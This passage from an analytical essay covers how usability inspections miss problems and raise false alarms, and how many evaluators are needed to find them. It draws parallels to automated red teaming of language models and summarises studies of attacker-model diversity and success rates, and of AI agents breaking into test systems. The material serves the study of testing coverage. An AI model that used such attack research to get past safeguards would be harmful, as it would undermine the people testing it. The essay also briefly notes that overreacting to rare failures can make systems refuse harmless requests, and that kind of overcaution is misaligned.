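There were 39 such misses, and chance alone would have produced about 37. Lauesen and Musgrove found no significant difference between the two kinds of team, and concluded that user tests might have had a slight advantage on one or two problems. The third row is a little suspicious, since seven problems each turned up in three user tests and in no review, but a table of this kind is likely to contain a surprising number by chance.

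A test that detects no difference does not prove there is none. Teams could also report at most 50 problems, and the seven that reported 49 or 50 may have left out some they had noticed. Still, the result rules out attributing the 35 percent to the absence of users.

Lauesen and Musgrove are careful about how far this goes. They normally expect an early inspection to find about half of the problems that users have, and they list four conditions that made CUE-4 different:

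- The site was live, so reviewers could try things out and act as their own test users.
- The teams were among the best in the world.
- Few problems were common enough for many teams to notice. Developers had probably removed most of those already, as the site had been in daily use for about a year.
- Both kinds of team worked hard to think of unusual booking situations.

When an inspector works from a paper mock-up, a developer usually has to explain the screens, and the inspector tends to check them one at a time instead of carrying out a task. Lauesen and Musgrove warn that inspectors can overlook even serious task failures under these conditions.

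They also analyzed the 49 serious problems in CUE-4, those that at least one team had classed as a task failure. For 31 of these, only one team had given that rating. Reviewers gave 20 of these 31 ratings and user-test teams gave 11. If all 17 teams had been equally likely to give such a rating, the probability of 11 or fewer coming from user-test teams would have been 3.8 percent.

CUE-4 provides little evidence about whether good reviewers catch the problems that stop people from finishing a task. Taken at face value, its results suggest that reviewers were better at finding serious problems. Lauesen and Musgrove think reviewers rated isolated problems too severely, because experts find it hard to judge how much trouble something will cause an ordinary user. Too few serious problems had ratings from several teams to show which explanation is right.

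### Chance misses and structural misses

CUE-4 makes it necessary to distinguish chance misses from structural misses. A chance miss is a problem that one inspector overlooks but another could well catch with the same method and information. A structural miss is a problem that no inspector would catch without a different method or better information.

Most of the 39 misses in CUE-4 seem to be due to chance. So do many of the first analyst's misses in the walkthrough study, since someone less tired might have filled in the actions he left blank. At Hewlett-Packard, none of the four specialists found more than 42 of the 105 problems they reported between them. The home directory fault is different, because a second walkthrough team with the same kind of task would have had no more reason than the first to delete the directory.

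In synthetic red teaming, a developer can easily run a simulated user a thousand times, and a later run may catch a failure that an earlier one missed by chance. But more runs will not catch a failure that depends on something the simulation leaves out.

Whether a miss is structural depends on the method. A heuristic evaluator can click on anything, but a cognitive walkthrough stays on the correct path. The first analyst in Jacobsen and John's study noticed this limitation and added a task that included making mistakes and trying to undo them. Only three of the 167 entries in their count of misses involved a route that users took and an analyst had not considered. Users leaving the correct path may explain few misses, but the home directory fault shows that such a miss can be severe.

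Missing context was much more common. Of the 52 problems that the analysts could have predicted, 19 concerned features that the authoring tool lacked and its specification never mentioned. For example, some users wanted to search the text. Neither analyst predicted any of these 19 problems. Every control on the screen can pass all four walkthrough questions even if the control that the user needs does not exist. Jacobsen and John point out that an analyst could have invented a task that involved finding a passage, but that requires some idea of what teachers do with long documents.

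Other problems arise from a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. Lauesen and Musgrove describe a program for hotel staff in which a user wanted to extend a guest's stay by one night. The user marked the whole stay, including the nights already booked, and clicked "Book". The program displayed a message that the room was not free for the whole period and suggested another room. Marking a period and clicking "Book" is the normal way to reserve a room, and the message was true. The user was bewildered because the guest occupying the room was the one who wanted to stay. An inspector could check the room grid and then the error message and approve both. To see the problem, the inspector would have to imagine a guest deciding to extend a stay.

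Repetition can have a similar effect. In the authoring tool, users had to create a frame before they could insert a picture or a piece of text. This took six actions, and the first analyst needed the sequence twelve times, so he analysed it once and referred back to it. This and another shortcut saved him from analysing 117 nearly identical actions. Jacobsen and John observe that users would probably find those actions tedious too. The analyst had felt the tedium himself, but he treated it as a nuisance of the method and worked around it.

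Inspectors may also miss problems because they know the product too well. Lauesen and Musgrove note that when a developer explains the screens before an inspection, the inspector may no longer see what would confuse a newcomer. They say the same of expert users who have helped with development. Law and Hvannberg saw a possible sign of this in their study. Of the problems that only one evaluator reported, the evaluator who already knew the website found 13 major and 3 minor ones, while her colleague, who was new to it, found 9 minor ones. They suggest that familiarity had made the first evaluator less sensitive to small difficulties, although the two had different training and could have differed for many other reasons.

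Missing context is hard to fix because inspectors have to learn about the work to understand what users will want, and in doing so they pick up vocabulary and habits that newcomers lack. Hiring more inspectors with the same background does not solve this problem.

Jacobsen and John suggest several changes to the walkthrough itself. Analysts should start from realistic tasks and then check which functions those tasks leave out. They should imagine several users instead of one, and describe each as fully as a character in a novel, so that they are less likely to substitute themselves for the user. After finding a problem, they should ask whether it affects other parts of the system. People with different backgrounds should do the analysis together. These proposals fit the causes in the table, but Jacobsen and John did not test whether the changes reduce the number of missed problems.

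### Blind users and accessibility guidelines

Accessibility research also shows a structural limit of inspection, because inspectors in that field often check websites against a detailed published standard. *Guidelines are only half of the story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) reports 1,383 instances of problems that 32 blind people had while carrying out tasks on 16 websites. Only 50.4 percent of these fell under any of the success criteria, the specific requirements for a page, in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.0, which were the international standard at the time.

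No inspector using this checklist, however careful, would therefore have had a rule to cite for the other half of the problems. This measures what the checklist covers, not how many problems inspectors miss, because someone who knows how blind users navigate may notice problems that the standard leaves out. Some websites had also used a technique that the guidelines recommend, and blind users still had the problem it was supposed to prevent.

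## Problems that inspectors report and users never meet

Inspectors also predict many problems that users never have. In a pooled count of three studies from 1998 and 1999, 36 percent of the problems were hits, which inspectors predicted and users experienced. Another 21 percent were misses, which only users experienced, and 43 percent were false alarms, which only inspectors predicted. Validity, the share of predictions that were hits, was therefore 36 ÷ (36 + 43), or about 0.46.

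The three studies behind that figure examined different things. Catani and Biers compared paper, screenshot and fully functioning prototypes and, according to the research firm MeasuringU, found no difference in the number or severity of problems. Rooden, Green and Kanis predicted people's difficulties with a coffeemaker from design models, and Stanton and Stevenage studied how people learn to predict human error. The pooled count suggests that false alarms are common, but it does not give a rate for heuristic evaluation or any other single method.

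The first analyst in the walkthrough study of the science-teaching tool seems to have raised fewer false alarms. *Evaluating a multimedia authoring tool* (John and Mashyna, 1997) checked his predictions against the problems of four users, and Jacobsen and John give his share of false alarms as 27 percent. Their recount with eight users shows how much such a figure depends on which predictions one includes. Of his 46 predictions, 32 could not have come up in the tests, because 18 concerned features that the developers had not built yet, 13 concerned features that they had changed, and one came from misreading the specification. Of the remaining 14, six were hits, two were false alarms, and six involved functions that none of the eight users tried. His validity is 0.75 (6 of 8) without those last six and 0.43 (6 of 14) if they count as false alarms.

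Neither answer is satisfactory. If users never reach the situation in which an inspector expects trouble, the test provides no evidence about that prediction.

### Ninety-nine analysts and a drawing editor

*Understanding inspection methods* (Cockton and Woolrych, 2001) reports a study designed to avoid this difficulty. Ninety-nine analysts, working in groups, did a heuristic evaluation of the drawing editor in PowerPoint 4.0. They described each problem on a structured form, which made their predictions easier to merge. Cockton and Woolrych then wrote user-test tasks to take people through every situation where the analysts had predicted a problem.

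Even so, 65 percent of the predictions were false, which gives a validity of about 0.35.

The same design makes the study a poor measure of thoroughness. Tasks written around predictions keep users in the parts of a program that the analysts already considered, so problems that nobody predicted are less likely to appear. A thoroughness score from such a test would probably be too high.

The study also raises doubts about what the heuristics contributed, since 69 percent of predictions cited an unsuitable one. Cockton and Woolrych could judge suitability because the analysts' training materials included questions for deciding whether each heuristic applied, and the analysts had to base their predictions on these questions. When analysts applied a heuristic correctly and the prediction was a hit, the problem tended to be minor or rare. Cockton and Woolrych suspect that analysts noticed the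 serious problems through common sense and then picked a heuristic to justify them.

Citing the wrong heuristic for a problem can also lead to a bad repair. Suppose users don't understand the label on a button, and the analyst reports this as an inconsistency. The developer may restyle the button to match its neighbours and leave the wording unchanged.

Cockton and Woolrych found that heuristics did little to help analysts think of possible problems and were very poor at weeding out improbable ones. This makes sense, because an analyst can use a principle like "provide feedback" to confirm that a message is missing, but not to tell whether its absence would bother anyone. After analysing the false predictions, they concluded that knowledge of the users, their tasks and the application would have been more useful.

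### Why the expected trouble does not come

Whether a flaw in a system causes difficulty depends on what the user knows, wants and pays attention to. Cockton and Woolrych point out that expert or highly motivated users may overcome a bad design. Others may never notice the flaw. For example, a misleading message in the status bar at the edge of a window has no effect on people who do not read it.

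In the PowerPoint study, for example, one prediction was that the status bar would give users wrong information while they manipulated text. Another was that users would miss much of what the bar displayed because it was poorly positioned. If they did miss it, the wrong information could hardly matter. An analyst who considers each feature separately has no reason to notice that, and may report both problems.

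The false alarms in Jacobsen and John's study were similar. The first analyst expected people to be unsure what they had copied, because the "Edit" menu did not show whether the clipboard held a picture or something else. He also objected to a cross-shaped cursor that replaced the usual text cursor over program code. The second analyst's only testable prediction was that users would need clearer feedback after adding a glossary entry. Several users got into these situations, and none had visible trouble.

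Jacobsen and John consider these three false alarms harmless because a developer could have made each change quickly and with little risk. In general, though, they argue for avoiding false alarms because teams often find more problems than they have time to fix, so work on an imaginary problem takes time away from a real one. Any change to an interface can also introduce a new problem. Cockton and Woolrych also worry that quick inspection methods may be so error-prone that they discredit the specialists who use them.

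In synthetic red teaming, the target does produce the harmful reply, but it may do so after a message that no ordinary user would send. A developer who treats such replies as a common risk could waste effort preventing them, as with fixing usability problems that users never meet, or could make the system refuse harmless requests.

The longer report form that seemed to raise validity may also have improved analysts' choice of heuristics. In Cockton, Woolrych and colleagues' *Changing Analysts' Tunes*, which used the form, the average share of predictions with an appropriate heuristic was 61 percent, up from 31 percent in the PowerPoint study. Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir give these figures in *Heuristic evaluation* (2007). They add that the original researchers attributed only part of the improvement to the form, and the rest to how analysts had searched for problems.

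### Giving a prediction every chance to come true

A prediction that user testing does not confirm may well be correct, because the researchers may have tested too few users or the wrong tasks. Some defenders of inspection use this argument to deny that false alarms exist. But if it excused every unconfirmed prediction, no result could ever count against an inspector.

Woolrych and colleagues answer this defence with falsification testing, which uses tasks designed to bring out each predicted problem, such as the misleading status bar in PowerPoint.

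The researchers first merged the analysts' reports into a single list of 12 predicted problems, taking care to preserve each analyst's meaning. They then worked out what a user would have to do to encounter each problem. For the status bar problem, the user would have to be working with text and follow the incorrect information in the status bar.

Next they wrote tasks that would lead users there. In the scenario, a fairly inexperienced person had to reproduce a sketch in PowerPoint for a coming presentation. The sketch contained text of several sizes, and the instructions told users not to change any sizes until they had entered all the text. Users therefore had to go back and resize text already on the slide, which is when the analysts expected the status bar to mislead them.

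The last step was to watch users try to resize the text. The prediction counted as a hit if a user followed the status bar and went wrong, and as a false alarm if every user resized the text without being misled. In the case of a false alarm, no one could still defend the prediction by saying that the test had never reached the right situation.

A task can test several predictions at once. To resize the text, users also had to find buttons on the toolbar, which the analysts had predicted would be too small and hard to tell apart. Some predictions needed no special task. For example, the analysts had complained that the cursor looked the same whether the user was drawing a circle or a square, and any trouble this caused would show up during ordinary drawing. For a later study with a longer list, one of the researchers used cards to group predictions that the same tasks could test.

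Falsification testing cannot measure thoroughness accurately, for the reason already given, and it can miss rare problems. By Andre's formula, a test with ten users has a 97 percent chance of revealing a problem that affects 30 percent of people, but only a 40 percent chance if the problem affects 5 percent. If none of the ten has a problem that inspectors predicted, that is good evidence that the problem isn't common, but it may still affect a small share of people. The result also applies only to the kind of people who took part, since someone who draws diagrams all day may have trouble with something that a newcomer never notices.

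Hits need careful interpretation too, because the instructions make users do things they might seldom do in their own work. A hit proves that the problem can occur, but not how often it will. Instructions can also give too much help. In one PowerPoint task, users were told to draw a box that did not hide the objects behind it, and that they could do this with the "no fill" option under the fill colour command. The test therefore could not show whether they would have found that option on their own.

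Hvannberg and colleagues used the same approach on EducaNext, a web portal where university teachers share material. Their 20 evaluators were 19 final-year computer science students and one graduate, who knew about usability evaluation but had little practice. Half used Nielsen's heuristics and half used principles from cognitive psychology. After removing duplicates and incomprehensible reports, the researchers had 85 predicted problems. They wrote eight tasks to expose these problems and tested the portal with ten university staff.

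Users confirmed 32 of the 85 predictions, so validity was 0.38, close to the result of the PowerPoint study. The choice of principles made no significant difference. Users had 58 problems in all, so thoroughness was 0.55, though this is probably too high because the tasks followed the predictions.

A few of the 53 may not be false alarms. The researchers had left eight predictions out of the tasks because they seemed trivial or depended on which content a user happened to open. If none of those eight was among the hits, excluding them would raise validity only to 0.42. The number of users is a bigger uncertainty. Of the 58 problems, 24 affected just one of the ten users, which suggests that testing more users would have revealed more problems, perhaps including some that the evaluators had predicted. Still, users would have to encounter more than a third of the 53 for validity to reach 0.6.

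### Language models as inspectors

Researchers have begun using language models for heuristic evaluations. A model can examine every screen without getting tired, but it may produce more reports than a person can easily check. Counting the false alarms requires deciding which problems are real, and recent studies have mostly left that decision to other inspectors.

In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 20 screenshots of a Brazilian public website with maps and data about mining. Three human experts had already found 66 problems on the site. GPT-4o reported 14 of these and another 27 that the researchers accepted as real.

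The researchers rejected a further 27 of GPT-4o's 111 reports as false positives, a rate they give as 24.3 percent. That total includes 43 reports that repeated an issue from another screenshot. Of the 68 distinct reports, 40 percent were false positives.

GPT-4o did relatively well with wording and visual layout, which are visible in a screenshot. It did worse with principles about what happens as someone uses a system:

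| Heuristic | Problems reported by the experts | Accepted problems reported by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| User control and freedom | 13 | 3 |
| Recognition rather than recall (sparing users from having to remember things) | 31 | 5 |
| Flexibility and efficiency of use | 14 | 2 |
| Helping users recover from errors | 2 | 0 |

The experts often assigned a problem to more than one heuristic, which inflates their counts, but the differences are large.

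Nine of the 27 false positives were guesses about behaviour that a still image cannot show. GPT-4o reported that nothing happened when a user clicked an item in the sidebar, but the researchers tried the website and found that it did respond. Three others were too vague to check, such as a complaint about high cognitive load. The researchers disagreed with the remaining 15 after looking at the screenshots. Some of these flaws did not exist, but others were matters of opinion. GPT-4o reported that the legend of a graph was too small and the researchers thought it was fine, but a user trying to read the graph would have been a better judge than either.

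*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) reports more favourable results for GPT-4, which found 73 percent of the problems in an apartment-rental app and 77 percent in a language-learning app. A group of five experienced evaluators found 57 percent of the problems in the first app, and another group of five found 63 percent in the second.

These percentages depend on how the researchers compiled the full list of problems. They merged the findings of GPT-4, the experts and five research assistants, then removed whatever they judged not to be a problem, without involving any users. Every accepted problem that only GPT-4 had reported therefore raised its score and lowered the experts'.

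The researchers removed 43 of GPT-4's reports for the rental app and 52 for the language app, compared with 6 and 3 of the experts' reports. Some of GPT-4's mistakes came from misreading the screen. It criticised the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as if it belonged to the app, and mistook a pop-up banner for a button that someone might tap by accident. Others came from a lack of knowledge about what is normal in such apps. The prompt may also have contributed, because it required at least two problems for each of the ten heuristics, while the sample instructions for the experts set no minimum.

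GPT-4 also had trouble with problems that involved more than one screen, finding 6 of the 13 across both apps while the experts found 11. One expert noticed that the language app used "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" inconsistently on different screens. GPT-4 missed some inconsistencies like this but reported the same unclear progress bar on five consecutive screens. A person who follows a task from start to finish can more easily notice both the inconsistency and the repetition.

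The two studies with users and the two without them can be put side by side:

| Study | Inspectors | Who decided which predictions were false | Share of distinct predictions classed as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockton and Woolrych | 99 analysts in groups | Users | 65% |
| Hvannberg and colleagues | 20 evaluators, nearly all students | Users | 62% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Five experts per app | Researchers | 7% and 4% |
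| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4 | Researchers | 31% and 37% |
| Guerino and colleagues | GPT-4o | Researchers | 40% |

In the only study that judged GPT-4 and people by the same standard, GPT-4 raised far more false alarms, so the results above don't show that it raises fewer. Nor do the 7 and 4 percent prove that experts are nearly always right. Some of the gap may be real, because Zhong and colleagues' experts had more experience than Hvannberg and colleagues' students, and the products were different. But a researcher who reads a report and finds it plausible is making much the same judgement as the inspector who wrote it. If both wrongly believe that users will read the status bar, the researcher counts a false alarm as a real problem, and counts a miss against another inspector who correctly ignored the status bar.

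Such a standard can also lead evaluators to reject a correct prediction. GPT-4 flagged a button for switching from the map to a list of apartments as attracting too much attention. Zhong and colleagues rejected this because rental apps commonly make that button stand out. They may be right, but this convention does not prove that the button causes no trouble for people looking for an apartment.

In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had GPT-4o inspect the source code of 30 websites in three separate sessions each. They measured how often the sessions agreed, without comparing the results to an outside standard. On average, two sessions agreed 84 percent of the time on whether a site had a problem under a given heuristic.

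That is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o reported a problem in about 81 percent of its assessments. Two sessions that reported problems at random at that rate would agree about 70 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.50, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The sessions gave exactly the same severity rating only 56 percent of the time. Platt and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not imply correctness. A model that raised the same false alarm in every session would be perfectly consistent.

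GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, and newer ones may misread fewer screens. That would not show whether their predictions match what users experience, but falsification testing could help answer that question. GPT-4 made 140 distinct predictions about the rental app, including those the researchers rejected. Hvannberg and colleagues tested most of their 85 predictions with eight tasks and ten users, who spent an average of 55 minutes each.

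## What adding more evaluators does

A company whose inspectors miss many problems can add more inspectors, and the first experiments on heuristic evaluation suggested that this works well. Nielsen and Molich had groups of 34 to 77 people, none of them usability experts, evaluate four interfaces, and scored each person's report against a list of known problems. On average, one person found 51 percent of the problems in a Danish information service and 38 percent in a design for a telephone directory. The averages were 26 and 20 percent for two services that callers operated with their telephone keys.

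Nielsen and Molich then drew thousands of random groups from the same people by computer, and counted a problem as found if anyone in the group had reported it. Groups of five found more than half of the problems even in the hardest interface, and Nielsen and Molich expected groups of that size to find about two thirds in general. Adding evaluators beyond about ten helped little.

Groups did better because their members noticed different things. Weak evaluators sometimes reported problems that most people had missed, and strong evaluators sometimes overlooked easy problems. A company also could not simply pick the best evaluators, because how well the 34 students who evaluated both telephone services did on one only weakly predicted how well they did on the other.

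The lists of known problems contained only what Nielsen, Molich and the evaluators had thought of, and no users tested the interfaces. The percentages therefore measure how quickly a small group approaches what a large group of similar people can find. Users may have had problems that nobody in the large group thought of.

### The evaluator effect

The evaluator effect is the tendency of evaluators who use the same method on the same system to report different problems. Researchers usually measure it by any-two agreement, which is the number of problems two evaluators both report divided by the number of distinct problems either reports. If one evaluator reports 14 problems and another reports 17, with 10 in common, they have reported 21 distinct problems and their agreement is 10/21, or 48 percent.

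*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, and they disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. They disagreed even when they followed the strict procedure of a cognitive walkthrough. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the disagreement to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem.

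People who analyse user tests also disagree, even when they watch the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators watched four videotaped sessions and listed 93 problems between them. All four noticed 20 percent of these, and 46 percent appeared on only one list. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals in two groups, each watching five users. The average professional reported about a third of the whole group's problems.

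In *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, Capra (2006) gave 44 practitioners and graduate students the same ten-minute recording. Each evaluator found an average of 22 percent of the problems and 34 percent of the severe ones. In a simulation based on these results, adding a second evaluator increased the number of severe problems found by 34 percent.

Capra's simulation also showed that a study with few evaluators overestimates each evaluator's thoroughness. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, explains why. If researchers build the full list of problems from the evaluators' own reports, a lone evaluator always scores 100 percent, and two evaluators who agree on nothing still average 50 percent.

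Sauro collected 33 figures for agreement between evaluators, and the median was 27 percent. Evaluators agreed more when they watched the same users. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues later reported an average of 48 percent for such studies in *Is What You See What You Get?* They also ran a study in which four evaluators watched 16 people look for a flight. Average agreement was 41 percent after the researchers removed design suggestions and other remarks that did not describe a user's difficulty, and would have been about 36 percent with those remarks included.

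Some of the disagreement between evaluators may come from the people who compare their lists. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators, working alone and then in teams, decide which of the problems they had found were the same, and asked ten experts to do so independently. All three ways of matching produced evaluator effects of similar size, but they differed fundamentally in which problems they matched. An agreement figure therefore shows how differently two people saw an interface only if the matching is reliable.

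The evaluator effect also makes user tests a less reliable standard for judging inspections. A person who analyses the recordings alone will probably overlook some of the users' difficulties, and an inspection's correct predictions of those difficulties will look like false alarms.

### The Nielsen and Landauer formula

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, proposed a formula for how the number of known problems grows as evaluators or test users are added. Suppose that one evaluator has probability p of finding a given problem, and so misses it with probability 1 − p. If evaluators work independently, the probability that i of them all miss it is (1 − p)ⁱ. At least one of them therefore finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁱ. For an interface with N problems that are all equally easy to find, the expected number found is:

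found(i) = N(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ)

This is N times Andre's formula for test users, so when p is 0.3, five evaluators again find about 83 percent of the problems.

Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to results from eleven interfaces, five tested with users and six inspected by evaluators. The fit was close, with an average p of 0.31, and the popular advice that five users are enough comes from this result. But p varied widely. It was 0.12 for users of an office package, so five users would find only 47 percent of the problems. It was 0.58 for specialists evaluating a telephone banking service, so five specialists would find 99 percent.

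*How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (SIGCHI Bulletin, 2001) describes a study by Jared Spool and colleagues in which 18 users found less than half of the predicted total of usability problems on a website. By the formula, p, the chance that one user finds a given problem, must have been below 0.04.

The formula can also estimate the total number of problems from the first few evaluations. A single evaluator finds Np problems on average and a pair finds Np(2 − p), so dividing the pair's average by the single evaluator's gives 2 − p. If single evaluators average 20 problems and pairs average 32, then 2 − p is 1.6, p is 0.4, and the interface has 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 problems. A manager could use this estimate to decide whether another evaluator is worth the cost.

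### When some problems are much harder to find

Nielsen and Landauer used one average p for all problems, though they knew that some are easier to find than others. They argued that random processes with different rates add up to a single process with the combined rate. This is true of the total number of reports, including repeats, but the formula counts distinct problems, and ten reports of the same obvious error add only one.

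Suppose an interface has 100 problems. Each evaluator has a 0.3 probability of finding each of the first 60, but only a 0.01 probability of finding each of the other 40. The average p is 0.184. The table shows the number of problems found in this case, the number the formula predicts from the average p, and the number found if evaluators cannot find the last 40 at all.

| Evaluators | All 100 problems have p = 0.184 | 60 have p = 0.3 and 40 have p = 0.01 | 60 have p = 0.3 and 40 have p = 0 |
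|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 64 | 52 | 50 |
| 10 | 87 | 62 | 58 |
| 20 | 98 | 67 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 85 | 60 |

In the middle case, a third of the problems remain after the second group of ten evaluators. That group finds only five new problems, so a manager might reasonably think that the search is nearly over. Nielsen and Landauer's estimate from single evaluators and pairs would make this worse, because it gives a total of about 63 problems. After five evaluators, the manager would expect 11 more when 48 remain.

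The last two columns are also hard to tell apart at first, since they differ by only four problems with ten evaluators. Adding more evaluators of the same kind eventually finds the remaining problems in one case, but in the other it never finds the 40 problems with p = 0, which are structural misses.

An experiment from 1992 shows how a whole group can have almost no chance of finding a problem. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, had three groups examine a printed dialogue from a telephone banking service:

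| | 31 computer science students | 19 usability specialists | 14 usability specialists who also knew telephone interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| Noticed that an error message came much too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Noticed that the service used "enter" and "press" for the same action | 0% | 32% | 57% |

None of the 31 students noticed the inconsistent wording, so a 32nd student probably wouldn't have either. A single usability specialist would have had about a one in three chance of noticing it. Groups of two or three people with both kinds of expertise found 81 to 90 percent of all the problems on the list, while it took 14 students to find more than 75 percent. An added evaluator with similar knowledge has about the same chance of noticing each problem as the others, so a problem they tend to miss is more likely to be found by adding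 someone with different knowledge.

The students' shared blind spot also shows why it is wrong to assume that evaluators err independently. Evaluators may work in separate rooms and still make the same mistakes because they took the same course or use the same checklist. Nielsen and Landauer acknowledged that their formula ignored likely correlations between problems, but found it accurate enough for practical purposes. They tested it against problems that somebody had found, so the test could not show how many problems everyone had missed.

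### Many runs of one language model

Running a language model again with the same instructions doesn't change its chance of finding each problem. The runs can be independent, as the formula requires, but they are more like one evaluator repeating the work than a group of different people. More runs therefore help only with failures that the model has some chance of finding with those instructions.

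How much this matters depends on how varied the model's output is. In the usability studies described earlier, Platt and colleagues found only moderate agreement among GPT-4o's repeated evaluations of the same websites after correcting for chance, so a second run can add something. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4's performance was stable over three months and across two accounts. But performance can be stable whether the model finds the same problems each time or different ones.

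*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests. The same model often gave similar answers when asked again, and different models sometimes produced the same long phrases. If this also happens in red teaming, switching to another company's model may add less variety than hiring a person with a different background.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that evidence. They point out that the original study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to unrelated ones. They still found some excess similarity with a stricter comparison, but better prompting reliably made answers more varied. They leave open whether the broader claim is true.

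Studies of automated attackers address red teaming more directly, and their results vary. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed three training runs of an attacker model. To measure variety, the researchers converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its content and calculated the average distance between attacks aimed at the same behaviour. The average distance fell from between 0.22 and 0.24 before training to about 0.14 at the end, while 17 to 34 percent of the attacks still succeeded. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed that the attacks were becoming more alike. However, all three runs used the same set of behaviours, and the researchers did not measure how many of the strategies that people use had been lost.

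Developers can reward an attacker for variety, but this does not always work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tried a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In one case, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on kinds of targets outside the training set, but slightly less often on familiar ones. With some other settings, training collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain.

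*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 400 attempts by language models to break into a test system. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs. It fully succeeded in 56 percent of those runs, compared with 85 percent for Gemini Flash-Lite, so the more reliable attacker is not necessarily better for exploring a system. But different paths can exploit the same weakness, and all the runs had the same target.

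*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that a tool for attacking AI agents kept covering new combinations of risk and strategy as it generated more tests. The tool's designers had defined the categories, so the result shows only that the tool had not yet exhausted their list.

Measures of variety are hard to compare for the same reason. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that each study measures diversity over its own set of strategies. It also distinguishes new techniques from new wordings of old ones, and reports that Google DeepMind rewards its automated red teamer for fundamentally different techniques, not for rewording. A defender would learn about only one weakness from a thousand rewordings of the same trick, even though they might look like a thorough search.

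### More evaluators, more false alarms

Adding evaluators also adds false alarms. In Cockton and Woolrych's data, thoroughness rose and then levelled off as they added analysts, while validity fell. Effectiveness peaked at seven and eight analysts, then declined slightly.

Validity falls because the merged list includes every prediction made by even one evaluator. Several evaluators will often report the same real, easy-to-find problem, which counts only once, but false alarms tend to overlap less. In Nielsen and Molich's experience, usually only one evaluator raised any particular false alarm, so each new evaluator adds more of them to the list.

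Suppose each evaluator of the hypothetical interface with 60 easier and 40 very hard problems also raises five false alarms that nobody else raises. Five evaluators find about 52 of the problems and raise 25 false alarms, for an effectiveness of 0.35. Twenty evaluators find about 67 and raise 100 false alarms, which lowers effectiveness to 0.27. If missing a problem is much worse than checking a false alarm, the larger group may still be the better choice.

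Cockton and Woolrych considered dropping 13 predictions, each made by only one analyst. Nine were false alarms and four were hits, and dropping them all would have lowered thoroughness, validity and effectiveness. They think it safer for analysts to meet and agree on a list, although a group can also throw out real problems or keep false ones.

Large numbers of automated runs create a similar burden. A judge model that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would produce about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000. Running the judge again on the flagged conversations will not remove these false alarms if it repeats the same mistake.

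### Estimating the problems that nobody found

The overlap between evaluators' lists gives some information about the problems they all missed. If most problems appear on several lists, the evaluators have probably found nearly everything that evaluators like them can find. If many problems appear on only one list, there are probably others that the evaluators could have found but didn't.

Ecologists face the same question when they count species from a limited number of field trips. They use an estimate developed by Anne Chao, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes as a lower bound on the number of species. With m teams, a problems that exactly one team reported and b problems that exactly two teams reported, the estimate is:

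unseen problems = (m − 1)/m × a² ÷ 2b

The estimate is about right if every problem is equally easy to find. If some are much harder than others, the true number is likely to be higher.

CUE-4, in which 17 teams evaluated one hotel website, provides the numbers needed. Lauesen and Musgrove counted 145 distinct problems, of which 54 came from one team only and 19 from exactly two. They did not estimate how many problems all the teams had missed, so the following is an original calculation from their counts:

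16/17 × 54² ÷ (2 × 19) ≈ 72

Adding these 72 problems to the 145 gives at least about 217. If this estimate is right, the 17 teams together found at most about two thirds of what teams like them could have reported.

The figure is rough. Each team could report at most 50 problems, so some teams may have left out problems they had noticed. These might have been new, which would raise the estimate, or might have matched a problem that only one other team reported, which would lower it. The total also depends on how Musgrove matched the reports. For example, she treated unreadable dark text on two different screens as one problem, and a stricter matcher would have counted two. Finally, the 145 problems include 34 that only expert reviewers reported, some of which may be false alarms.

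Chao's method can give too low an estimate. For the hypothetical interface with 100 problems, it estimates about 66 with ten evaluators, because they have found few of the 40 hard ones. With a hundred evaluators, it correctly estimates 100. But if the 40 hard problems have p = 0, the estimate is 60 however many evaluators take part, because problems that nobody can find don't affect the overlap between lists.

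A developer about to release an AI system may care less about how many failures remain unseen than about how often users will encounter one. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses this by using the number of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. In CUE-4, 54 problems were each reported by only one of the 17 teams. Dividing 54 by 17 suggests that an eighteenth team would have added about three new problems.

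*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to AI testing. The method calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a new type of failure. The developer can check the limit after every session and stop testing when it is low enough. Stopping this way would make an ordinary statistical limit unreliable.

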